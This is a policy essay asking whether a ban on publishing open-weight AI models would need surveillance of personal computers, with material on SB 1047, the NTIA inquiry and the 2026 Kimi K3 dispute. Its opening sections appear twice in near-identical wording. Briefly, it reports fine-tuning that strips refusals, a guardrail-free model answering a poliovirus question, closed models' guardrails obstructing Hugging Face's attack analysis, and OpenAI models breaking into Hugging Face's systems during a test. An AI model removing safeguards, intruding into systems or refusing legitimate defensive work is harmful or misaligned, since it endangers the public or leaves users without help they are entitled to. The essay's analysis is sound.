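# Does restricting open-weight AI require invasive enforcement?

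## The claim and who made it

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the weights a little at a time. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access to the model through their own service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. These models are called closed. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Many people call these models "open source".

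Since 2023, legislators and researchers have argued over whether governments should stop developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Supporters of a ban worry that someone will use such a model to, for example, build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some advocates of open models reply that a government could enforce a ban only by watching what people do on their own computers. If they are right, a ban would do far more harm than it seems to, and even people who take the danger seriously might reject it.

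Releasing a model's weights is difficult to reverse. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, explained why in the World Economic Forum's panel discussion *State of Generative AI* (2023). She said that once her laboratory released the weights of its multilingual model, anyone could copy the file, and the laboratory would no longer be able to track where people used it.

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, someone else can fine-tune the refusals away. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and one of the best-known defenders of open models, conceded in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter to his readers, that nobody knows a defence against this. He added that users also trick closed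 models into giving harmful answers. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can at least notice the trick and repair the service.

### Whom the enforcer would have to watch

People disagree about what counts as invasive, so it helps to sort enforcement by whom the state has to watch. Company-level enforcement puts duties on developers, websites that host model files, cloud companies and chip makers, without monitoring individuals. Customer-level enforcement requires companies to identify their customers, keep records on them or report them, much as banks do. Device-level enforcement involves inspecting or monitoring what people store and run on their own computers.

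The surveillance claim is about enforcement at the device level, and "invasive" has to mean at least that for the claim to be worth debating. Customer-level enforcement is harder to classify. A register of firms that rent ten thousand processors at a time reveals almost nothing to the state about anyone's private life, but I would not want to call a register of everyone who has downloaded a certain file harmless just because no inspector searches their laptops.

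## The claim and who made it

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text or images and adjust the weights a little at a time. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file and sell access to the model through their own service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. These models are called closed. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many people call such models "open source".

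Since 2023 legislators and researchers have argued over whether governments should stop developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Supporters of a ban worry that someone will use such a model to, for example, build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some advocates of open models reply that a government could enforce a ban only by watching what people do on their own computers. If they are right, a ban would be far more intrusive than it seems, and even people who take the danger seriously might reject it.

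Once a model's weights are published, they are difficult to take back. In the World Economic Forum's panel discussion *State of Generative AI* (2023), Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, said that once her laboratory released the weights of its multilingual model, anyone could copy the file and the laboratory could no longer track where people used it.

Holders of the weights can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, someone else may fine-tune the refusals away. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and one of the best-known defenders of open models, conceded in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter to his readers, that nobody knows a defence against this. He pointed out that users also trick closed models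 into giving harmful answers, but the developer of a closed model can at least notice the trick and repair the service.

### Whom the enforcer would have to watch

People disagree about what counts as invasive, so it helps to sort enforcement by whom the state has to watch. Company-level enforcement puts duties on developers, websites that host model files, cloud companies and chip makers, without monitoring individuals. Customer-level enforcement requires companies to identify their customers, keep records on them or report them, much as banks do. Device-level enforcement means inspecting or monitoring what people store and run on their own computers.

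The surveillance claim is about enforcement at the device level, so "invasive" should be judged in that sense. Customer-level enforcement is harder to classify. The state would learn almost nothing about anyone's private life from a register of firms that rent ten thousand processors at a time, but a register of every person who has downloaded a certain file would be hard to call harmless, even if no inspector searched a laptop.

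### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In autumn 2023, prominent advocates of open models talked mostly about market power. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times on 19 October that those who wanted to regulate AI research were after "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In a post on 29 October, quoted by DailyAI, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He argued that if regulation ended open models, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control "people's entire digital diet". He added that this was what kept him up at night, according to The Decoder's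 *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

Ng said much the same in an interview that week. SiliconANGLE (2023), in *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, quoted him as calling the licensing of AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and saying that some large companies spread fear of extinction because they don't want to compete with open source. In a letter that November, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he asked governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices, and not the underlying technology. On the World Economic Forum panel, he predicted "a tiny number of winners" if the lobbyists succeeded.

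Hassabis denied the charge. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and fears that AI could cause human extinction, pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His departure counts against the view that the fear is a corporate invention. It counts less against LeCun's position, because LeCun had said that Hinton was helping the lobbyists "inadvertently".

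LeCun and Ng also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition, and they call openness "an antidote, not a poison". They also acknowledge that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing does not imply support for releasing every model. The statement does not mention surveillance. It refers to monitoring once, where the signatories say they want to help regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems.

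Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, made the surveillance argument in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He observed that researchers have repeatedly reached the same performance by quite different methods. If a government restricts one method, he argued, they will move to another, and any method can in principle run on ordinary computers, alone or linked together. A regulator would therefore need open-ended authority over whatever people compute at home. Togelius called this "an absolute nightmare" and thought it unnecessary, since he saw no credible existential threat from AI.

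LeCun endorsed the essay within days. Benzinga's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Overbearing AI Regulations* quoted him as writing that regulating AI research and development "would lead to unacceptable levels of policing" and to restrictions on the "freedom to compute". He made this surveillance argument in one sentence and relied on a colleague's essay for it. The argument is hard to reconcile with what he told Wired the next month, in remarks that Business Insider repeated. He said that terrorists who wanted to exploit open-source AI would need "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect" (GPUs are the processors on which developers train models). If 2,000 processors are hard to hide, an enforcer can find at least some serious projects without looking inside anybody's home.

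Ng, by contrast, makes no surveillance argument in his November letter, his panel remarks or his 2024 writings on California's proposed AI law. He complains about cost, vagueness and lobbying.

### California's Senate Bill 1047

That proposal, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. (Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is usually counted in FLOP.)

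Ng compared the bill to a law that makes the manufacturer of an electric motor liable when a customer puts the motor in a bomb. In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he criticized the bill as vague. The draft he read would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of harms on which leading researchers disagree. Teams without revenue, he argued, could not pay the lawyers and auditors. By August the legislature had dropped the perjury provision. In a TIME op-ed that month, *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng welcomed the change but still predicted that compliance costs would discourage open releases. The Nation (2024) quoted a blunter objection from LeCun: "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

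Their complaint had a real basis, because the bill required a developer to assess in advance whether other people could modify its model into something dangerous, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control what other people do with it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had tried to address this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", so the duty to shut a model down did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded.

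None of this was device-level enforcement, but the bill did contain a customer-level duty. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model intended to do so. In the July version, as summarised by the law firm Foley (2024), they would also have had to keep records of customers' IP addresses. The definition of a cluster started at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need more than eleven days to reach 10^26 operations even at full theoretical speed, so the rule was aimed at data centre tenants rather than people with gaming computers. Ng does not mention these records in his letters or op-ed, and they were not among Newsom's reasons for the veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might prove just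 as dangerous, and took no account of where people deployed them.

### Howard's argument in four premises and a conclusion

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published the fullest version of the surveillance claim on 10 July 2023, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was answering *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on the most capable models, which he had seen in draft. The white paper proposed safety standards for such models, registration and reporting duties for developers, and some means of compelling compliance, possibly licences. Howard replied that the scheme could not work without something much worse. The premises of his argument follow, each with the task that would test it.

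1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will write a blackmail note with its pen. (This is a premise about models, and none of the enforcer's tasks tests it.)
2. So a government that insists on safety must deny the public the weights and leave people with a narrow service such as ChatGPT. (The task is to stop publication.)
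3. Weights copy freely. Thieves can obtain them by bribery or blackmail, and whoever has them can pass them on at no cost. (The task is to withdraw copies that people already hold.)
4. People can join their home computers over the internet to train new models. Howard noted that gamers owned more computing capacity than the AI industry did, and that volunteers had already pooled their machines for scientific projects such as Folding@home. (The task is to prevent the training of an equivalent model.)
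5. So control must reach every computer. Only the bombing of data centres and "global surveillance of all computers", Howard concluded, would secure the compliance that the white paper sought. (This is the conclusion, and it depends on how the three tasks turn out.)

To support the last step, Howard quotes a paper by Yonadav Shavit, another contributor to the white paper. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement through chips would mean policing citizens' personal computers and would be ethically unacceptable. He gives this as a reason not to go that far, but Howard takes it as an admission that success requires such policing.

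Premise 1 is true, and Ng says the same. But it is also true of cars and medicines, which governments regulate without demanding a guarantee. Howard's step from premise 1 to premise 2 assumes a government that will accept nothing short of certainty. Anderljung and colleagues instead wanted a model's release to depend on its assessed risk, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted deployment to no deployment. They did think it might be prudent to hold back open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe, so premise 2 describes their position accurately for some models, but not for most.

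The step to the conclusion has the same gap. If the aim is that nobody anywhere has the model, one surviving copy or one successful group of hobbyists defeats it, so the enforcer must look everywhere. A government that only wanted fewer people to have the model, or wanted to delay their access by two years, could search much less widely. Howard can fairly reply that he is discussing the case in which AI becomes powerful enough to justify such rules. In that case, a single copy in the wrong hands might be a disaster, and a partial restriction would be worth less. How much less is an empirical matter, and he does not try to estimate it in his essay.

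### Two claims that come apart

In the same essay, Howard also makes the concentration claim, that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. That claim is logically independent of the claim about invasive enforcement.

Compliance costs and market shares are evidence about whether restricting open weights concentrates power, but not about how the restrictions would be enforced. If a government could enforce a ban entirely through a dozen companies, without inspecting anyone's computer, those companies might still end up with the whole market because nobody else could afford to comply. LeCun and Ng would then be right about concentration, even though Howard would be wrong about surveillance. If a government instead forbade everybody, including the largest companies, to run models above a certain capability, no company would gain power over AI from the rule, but the police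 might still have to search private computers for old copies.

The claims even conflict slightly. If premise 3 is right that weights leak easily, the big companies will not keep their advantage for long. Howard answers that the leaks would go to the wrong people. Hundreds of firms could pay the $100 million or so that he thought a leading model cost in 2023, criminals could steal one, and the law-abiding public would be left with the restricted service. His answer is coherent, but it describes a ban that fails, whereas the surveillance claim is about what a ban would need to succeed.

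### Regulating use instead

Howard would regulate what people do with models and leave training and publication free. Someone who causes harm with a model would be liable for it, and the maker of the tool generally would not. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would harden that infrastructure. Howard admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer, if such printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, would be a big job, but he considers it smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. He argued for regulating applications again in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (April 2024), a letter against the California bill. LeCun and Ng take the same position.

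Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the proposal. In passages that Howard quotes, they argue that new capabilities are hard to predict and hard to detect without intensive testing, so rules that do not require testing before deployment may miss severe risks. They add that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would probably leave some of the gravest risks uncovered. Howard calls the point about testing a non sequitur, arguing that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

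Howard is right about a model that stays on its developer's machines, but a developer who publishes a model gives up any say over who uses it. Liability will restrain a hospital considering buying a careless diagnostic system, but it will do little to deter someone planning a mass killing. To stop that person, Howard has to rely on hardened laboratories and printers. Whether those would be enough is a serious question that, unfortunately, neither side pursued further.

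LeCun has since left Meta but has not changed his mind. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he warned again that a handful of American and Chinese companies would come to filter everyone's information. He thought the danger of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, but he did not mention surveillance. He also promoted Project Tapestry, in which partners in many countries would train one shared model on their own computers, keep their data at home and exchange only the numbers that the model learns. If the project works, it will lend some support to the idea behind premise 4, that a capable model does not need one giant data centre. But the participants he listed were academic groups and firms such as IBM, Nvidia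 and Intel, all of which a regulator could easily find.

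## Stopping publication through developers, hosting sites and cloud companies

Howard's argument looks weakest when applied to stopping publication, because if a developer obeys the law and keeps its weights private, the state has nobody else to watch. Enforcement gets harder when developers are in other countries, or when rules try to let some people have a model and not others.

### From a definition to a ban

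Legislators first have to decide which models a rule covers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and could pose a serious risk to security or public health. It also used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in California's bill. A developer knows a model's parameter count and number of training operations before publishing it, so this step puts a duty only on companies.

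Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger applies here too. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A threshold low enough to cover such models will also cover university groups and hobbyists, so enforcement could no longer be limited to companies.

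Testing before release is also the developer's duty. Critics call it pointless for open models because anyone can remove the safety training afterwards. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, addresses this objection in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Much like Ng, MacCarthy replies that closed models are vulnerable too. A better reply is that testers can remove the guardrails themselves and judge the model by what it does without them.

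A flat ban on publishing a model that fails testing is less intrusive than the milder measures NTIA also listed, because it regulates only the developer. Those measures include licences for firms that receive the weights, release in stages, and access for vetted researchers only. They require the developer to find out who is requesting access, which extends enforcement to customers. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would similarly require developers to run "know-your-customer" checks, which would destroy the models' openness.

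The last step is to bar other companies from passing the model on. NTIA suggested that the government could order AI platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Hugging Face, the best-known site of this kind, would only have to check files on its own servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could easily drop a forbidden model from the ready-to-run models they offer, but to stop a customer from renting bare machines and uploading a private copy, they would have to look at what the customer runs. That goes beyond keeping a register of customers. It falls short of device-level enforcement because the machines belong to the cloud company, but a hospital with patient records on them might still find it intrusive.

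### NTIA's inquiry of 2024

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models and to recommend a policy. NTIA, an agency within the department, published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) that February. It asked what measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights, whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and whether hosting services should carry models that don't meet safety standards.

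NTIA received 332 comments. In its summary, supporters of restriction argued that it would make models harder for malicious people to adapt for harm, especially models trained on biological data, and would deny rival states a base to build on. Opponents answered that it would slow safety research, make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine and drive investment to more permissive countries. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, added in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the line between open and closed models is somewhat arbitrary, that open models increase competition, and that the First Amendment limits how the government may regulate their publication.

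NTIA considered whether to restrict the weights, to monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or to accept and even promote openness. It chose the second option, recommending that the government not restrict the weights "at this time" but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and keep the power to restrict certain classes of model later.

NTIA reached this conclusion using a test of "marginal risk". A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. If a model explains how to make a known poison but a search engine gives the same explanation, there is no marginal risk. If last year's open model also gives it, banning this year's model would not reduce that risk. The test is sensible,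 but every release lowers the marginal risk of the next one, so a series of small increases in risk could pass even if the same total increase in a single release would fail. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA based its advice on a lack of evidence, having found too little to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It mentioned enforcement only in passing. It wrote that officials should take "legal and international enforcement challenges" into account when they set thresholds, and that American restrictions would accomplish less if other countries did not join in. Both points are doubts about how effective a ban would be. NTIA treated privacy mainly as a benefit of open models, because people who run a model on their own machines need not share their data with its developer. It did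 call compelled disclosure potentially "intrusive", but it was worried about companies' proprietary information. It did not argue anywhere in its policy chapter that a restriction would require the state to watch individuals.

NTIA's evidence is now old. In 2024 the agency could write that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet already did. It also recognized that its method might prove a model dangerous only after someone had released it.

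### Washington after Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Independent rankings put K3 among the world's top three models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), although Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best closed models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

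The Entity List is the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. Listing a laboratory would in effect have barred American companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). An interagency panel had already approved listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than a hundred other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Such listings would have restricted which models American businesses use, without requiring searches of anyone's laptop.

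The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed it by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They admit "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure.

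The coalition repeats the concentration claim and adds a security argument. It had strong reason to make the surveillance claim too but left it out, possibly because the measures under discussion were aimed at companies.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in the company's statement of 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open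 or closed.

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defence. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccination campaign takes years. An incident that month supported the signatories, however. Uren recounts that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their guardrails got in the way. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. This is decent evidence that open models help defenders in cybersecurity, but it has very little bearing on biology.

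In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) argues that restrictions would push the rest of the world to build on tools from outside America. He regards distillation as learning from observed results, not theft, and in his headline he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that limits on access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors.

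Masnick has a point about the effect, because rules on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories that publish the best open models, whether or not the rules mention weights. Mandatory testing also implies some restriction, since developers could ignore the results if failing had no consequences. MacCarthy openly says that reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail.

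Washington did much less than it had threatened. The administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, MacCarthy noted in August. By mid-October the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes milder measures, including procurement bans, technical defences at American companies and support for domestic open models. A procurement ban restricts only the government's own purchases. In November Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Washington's latest restrictions as of late November concerned chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model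 development* (2026).

### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

The most common objection to a ban is that only honest people would obey it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication. An American ban would stop American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

MacCarthy compares this argument to the gun lobby's slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments ban guns anyway, along with copyright infringement and child pornography. He also argues that outlaws could not easily use a banned model. They would need to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

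MacCarthy overstates the case. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to receive an order, as NTIA noted. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for very large models. People can run the smaller Chinese models on their own computers, but the larger ones generally need a cloud setup, and Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it appeared. A ban that binds cloud companies would make a model of that size much harder to use, but it would do almost nothing about a model that fits on a gaming computer. Even for the largest models, the ban would work well only if cloud companies checked what their customers upload.

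Nobody in the debate puts a number on how much misuse a company-level ban would prevent. Peng and Amodei expect it to prevent practically none, though Amodei is talking about a ban on use by American businesses, which is narrower than a ban on hosting. MacCarthy expects the models to move to the dark web and become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else there, such as stolen credit card details. Stolen card details still find buyers, so his comparison suggests that a ban would deter people who are merely curious or unwilling to make an effort, but would only inconvenience organised criminals. It would therefore be worth having against fraud or harassment by thousands of amateurs, but much less useful against one competent group with a virus.

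His example of child pornography also counts against his argument, because police enforce those laws by seizing suspects' computers as well as by acting against hosting sites. They don't monitor everybody's computer, so the comparison doesn't prove Howard right, but it does show that enforcement of a ban on a file tends to extend beyond the hosts.

Peng's objection, however, assumes that someone has already published the model. If an American developer never releases the weights, the public has no file to share, and the ban works completely unless someone steals the weights from the company's servers. NTIA also expected restrictions to help most before a model's release.

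### Developers beyond the law's reach

Moonshot can publish its models from Beijing regardless of what the US government decides. MacCarthy concedes that this is the real enforcement problem. According to another essay in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users worldwide towards Chinese models. Brookings adds that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation.

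MacCarthy's remedy is an agreement with China. He notes that the two governments already cooperate against child pornography networks and online scam centres, and that talks on AI safety were due to start in September 2026. To give the United States more leverage, he would make compliance with safety requirements a condition of access to the American market, for both open and closed models. Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it serves China's interest too.

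Beijing may have its own reasons to restrict publication. It was reportedly considering export limits on open-weight models in July, and Uren doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. If both governments restricted publication, enforcement would fall mostly on a fairly small number of well-known companies. If they can't agree, a government determined to keep a foreign file out has only worse options, which are to filter its population's internet connections or pursue the people who download the file. Both go well beyond enforcement against companies, and MacCarthy proposes neither.

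### The free-speech objection

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights may also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts have given some protection to software code, and opponents of restriction want the same for weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answers that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of licensing, similarly argues that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would give them the strongest protection.

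The question is open, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) sensibly recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections whatever the answer. The free-speech objection doesn't depend on whether enforcement requires surveillance, because a court could strike down a licence even if the government enforced it through three companies and without inspections.

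### The export directive of June 2026

Closed models can lead to identity checks as well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to Cody (2026) in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*.

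The directive was addressed to one company, but that company could have complied and stayed in business only by checking every user's nationality. Any rule that admits some people and excludes others would create this pressure to check users, whether the model is open or closed. A flat ban on publication does not create that pressure by itself.

Stopping publication may expose people to monitoring indirectly, by moving them from open models to closed ones. Amodei considers it a disadvantage of open weights that developers find it very hard to monitor how people use them. But this appeals to people who run a model at home to keep medical or legal questions private. If the best models are all closed, they must send those questions to a company to use them. The company can read the questions, and a government can order it to hand them over.

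## Withdrawing copies that people already hold

Howard's third premise, that weights copy freely, is true of models that have already been published, and every copy is as good as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A downloaded model runs without its developer, so the developer can't disable it by closing an account or switching off a server. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

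Physical goods are hard to withdraw, and model weights are harder because people can copy them quickly. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) recounts that Congress has had to find almost $5 billion to remove Chinese telecoms equipment from rural American networks, and that the work is unfinished six years later. Sharma concludes that weights can't be "ripped out like radios".

### What an enforcer could still do

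The mildest step is to remove the file from public sites. This is company-level enforcement, and it makes the model harder for new users to find but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

A government could also forbid businesses to use the model. Inspectors would audit firms rather than homes, and most firms would obey because they have a lot to lose. Withdrawal is easiest where the government owns the machines. A defence bill passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. According to Sharma, every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, and a true ban on downloading may not be lawful. Private licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

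Punishing possession requires enforcement at the device level, because the evidence is on someone's computer. Police can search suspects' devices under a warrant, so this need not mean watching everyone. The last option is to search or scan everyone's devices, which is what Howard warned about.

### Who could run a banned model at home

Someone who holds a copy of a model still needs a computer that can run it. To run the model at a useful speed, the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. People often compress models to half a byte per parameter, which somewhat reduces their quality. A compressed model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB, and one with a trillion needs 500 GB, plus some memory for the text it is processing.

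| Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary gaming computer |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A desktop AI machine with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A rented server with eight data-centre chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Two such servers |

In July 2026, about a quarter of the computers in a survey of gamers had 16 GB of graphics memory and another quarter had 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026). HotHardware suspects that the first figure includes many machines without a real 16 GB graphics card. Either way, a 70-billion-parameter model is too big for most gaming computers, but a hobbyist could still run one. NVIDIA was selling a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory for $4,699 in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that AMD is moving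 to 192 GB.

Running a model at home becomes awkward at about a trillion parameters. Apple stopped selling a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory in March, probably because of a global memory shortage, according to MacRumors (2026). A rented server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB, which is more than enough for a model of that size.

The leading open models are now bigger than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October it scored 55 on an independent index on which the best closed model scored 58. It uses only about 104 billion parameters at each step, which makes it faster, but those parameters keep changing from step to step, so the whole file should still be in memory.

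Experience with its predecessor, Kimi K3, which is the same size, is consistent with the arithmetic. The K3 files take up 1.56 TB, slightly more than the formula gives. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page ran the model on two servers with a total of sixteen H200 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Ollama, a program that people normally use to run models on their own machines, also lists K3 but runs it on Ollama's servers.

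Home use is still possible, though. Another user on Moonshot AI's page estimated that sixteen of Nvidia's desktop machines could run K3, would cost a little over $100,000, and would together draw about as much power as an electric kettle. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it, but sixteen machines would have 2,048 GB of memory between them, enough to hold the file. A criminal group with that much money could therefore run a leading model in a garage without any cloud company knowing.

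Still, most people need someone else's computers to run the largest models, though not the smaller ones, and a government can regulate the owners of those computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways of overseeing models while they run and finds that fifteen rest on technology commercial providers already use. These methods are less effective when people run open models on their own hardware. Even in the cloud, monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

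Small models also catch up with large ones. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the true lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for the tests. If that still holds, keeping a giant model out of the cloud might delay people from running a comparable one at home by about a year. The delay would be longer if the government had also stopped publication, because someone has to train and publish the smaller model first.

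### Guns, songs and abuse images

MacCarthy compared a ban on weights to the bans on guns, copyright infringement and child pornography. The comparisons look rather different when applied to getting back what people already have.

Guns are the least similar to model weights. After the Port Arthur massacre of 1996, Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 firearms, and each one destroyed left one fewer in the country. Someone who hands in a hard drive with a banned model on it may still have another copy of the model.

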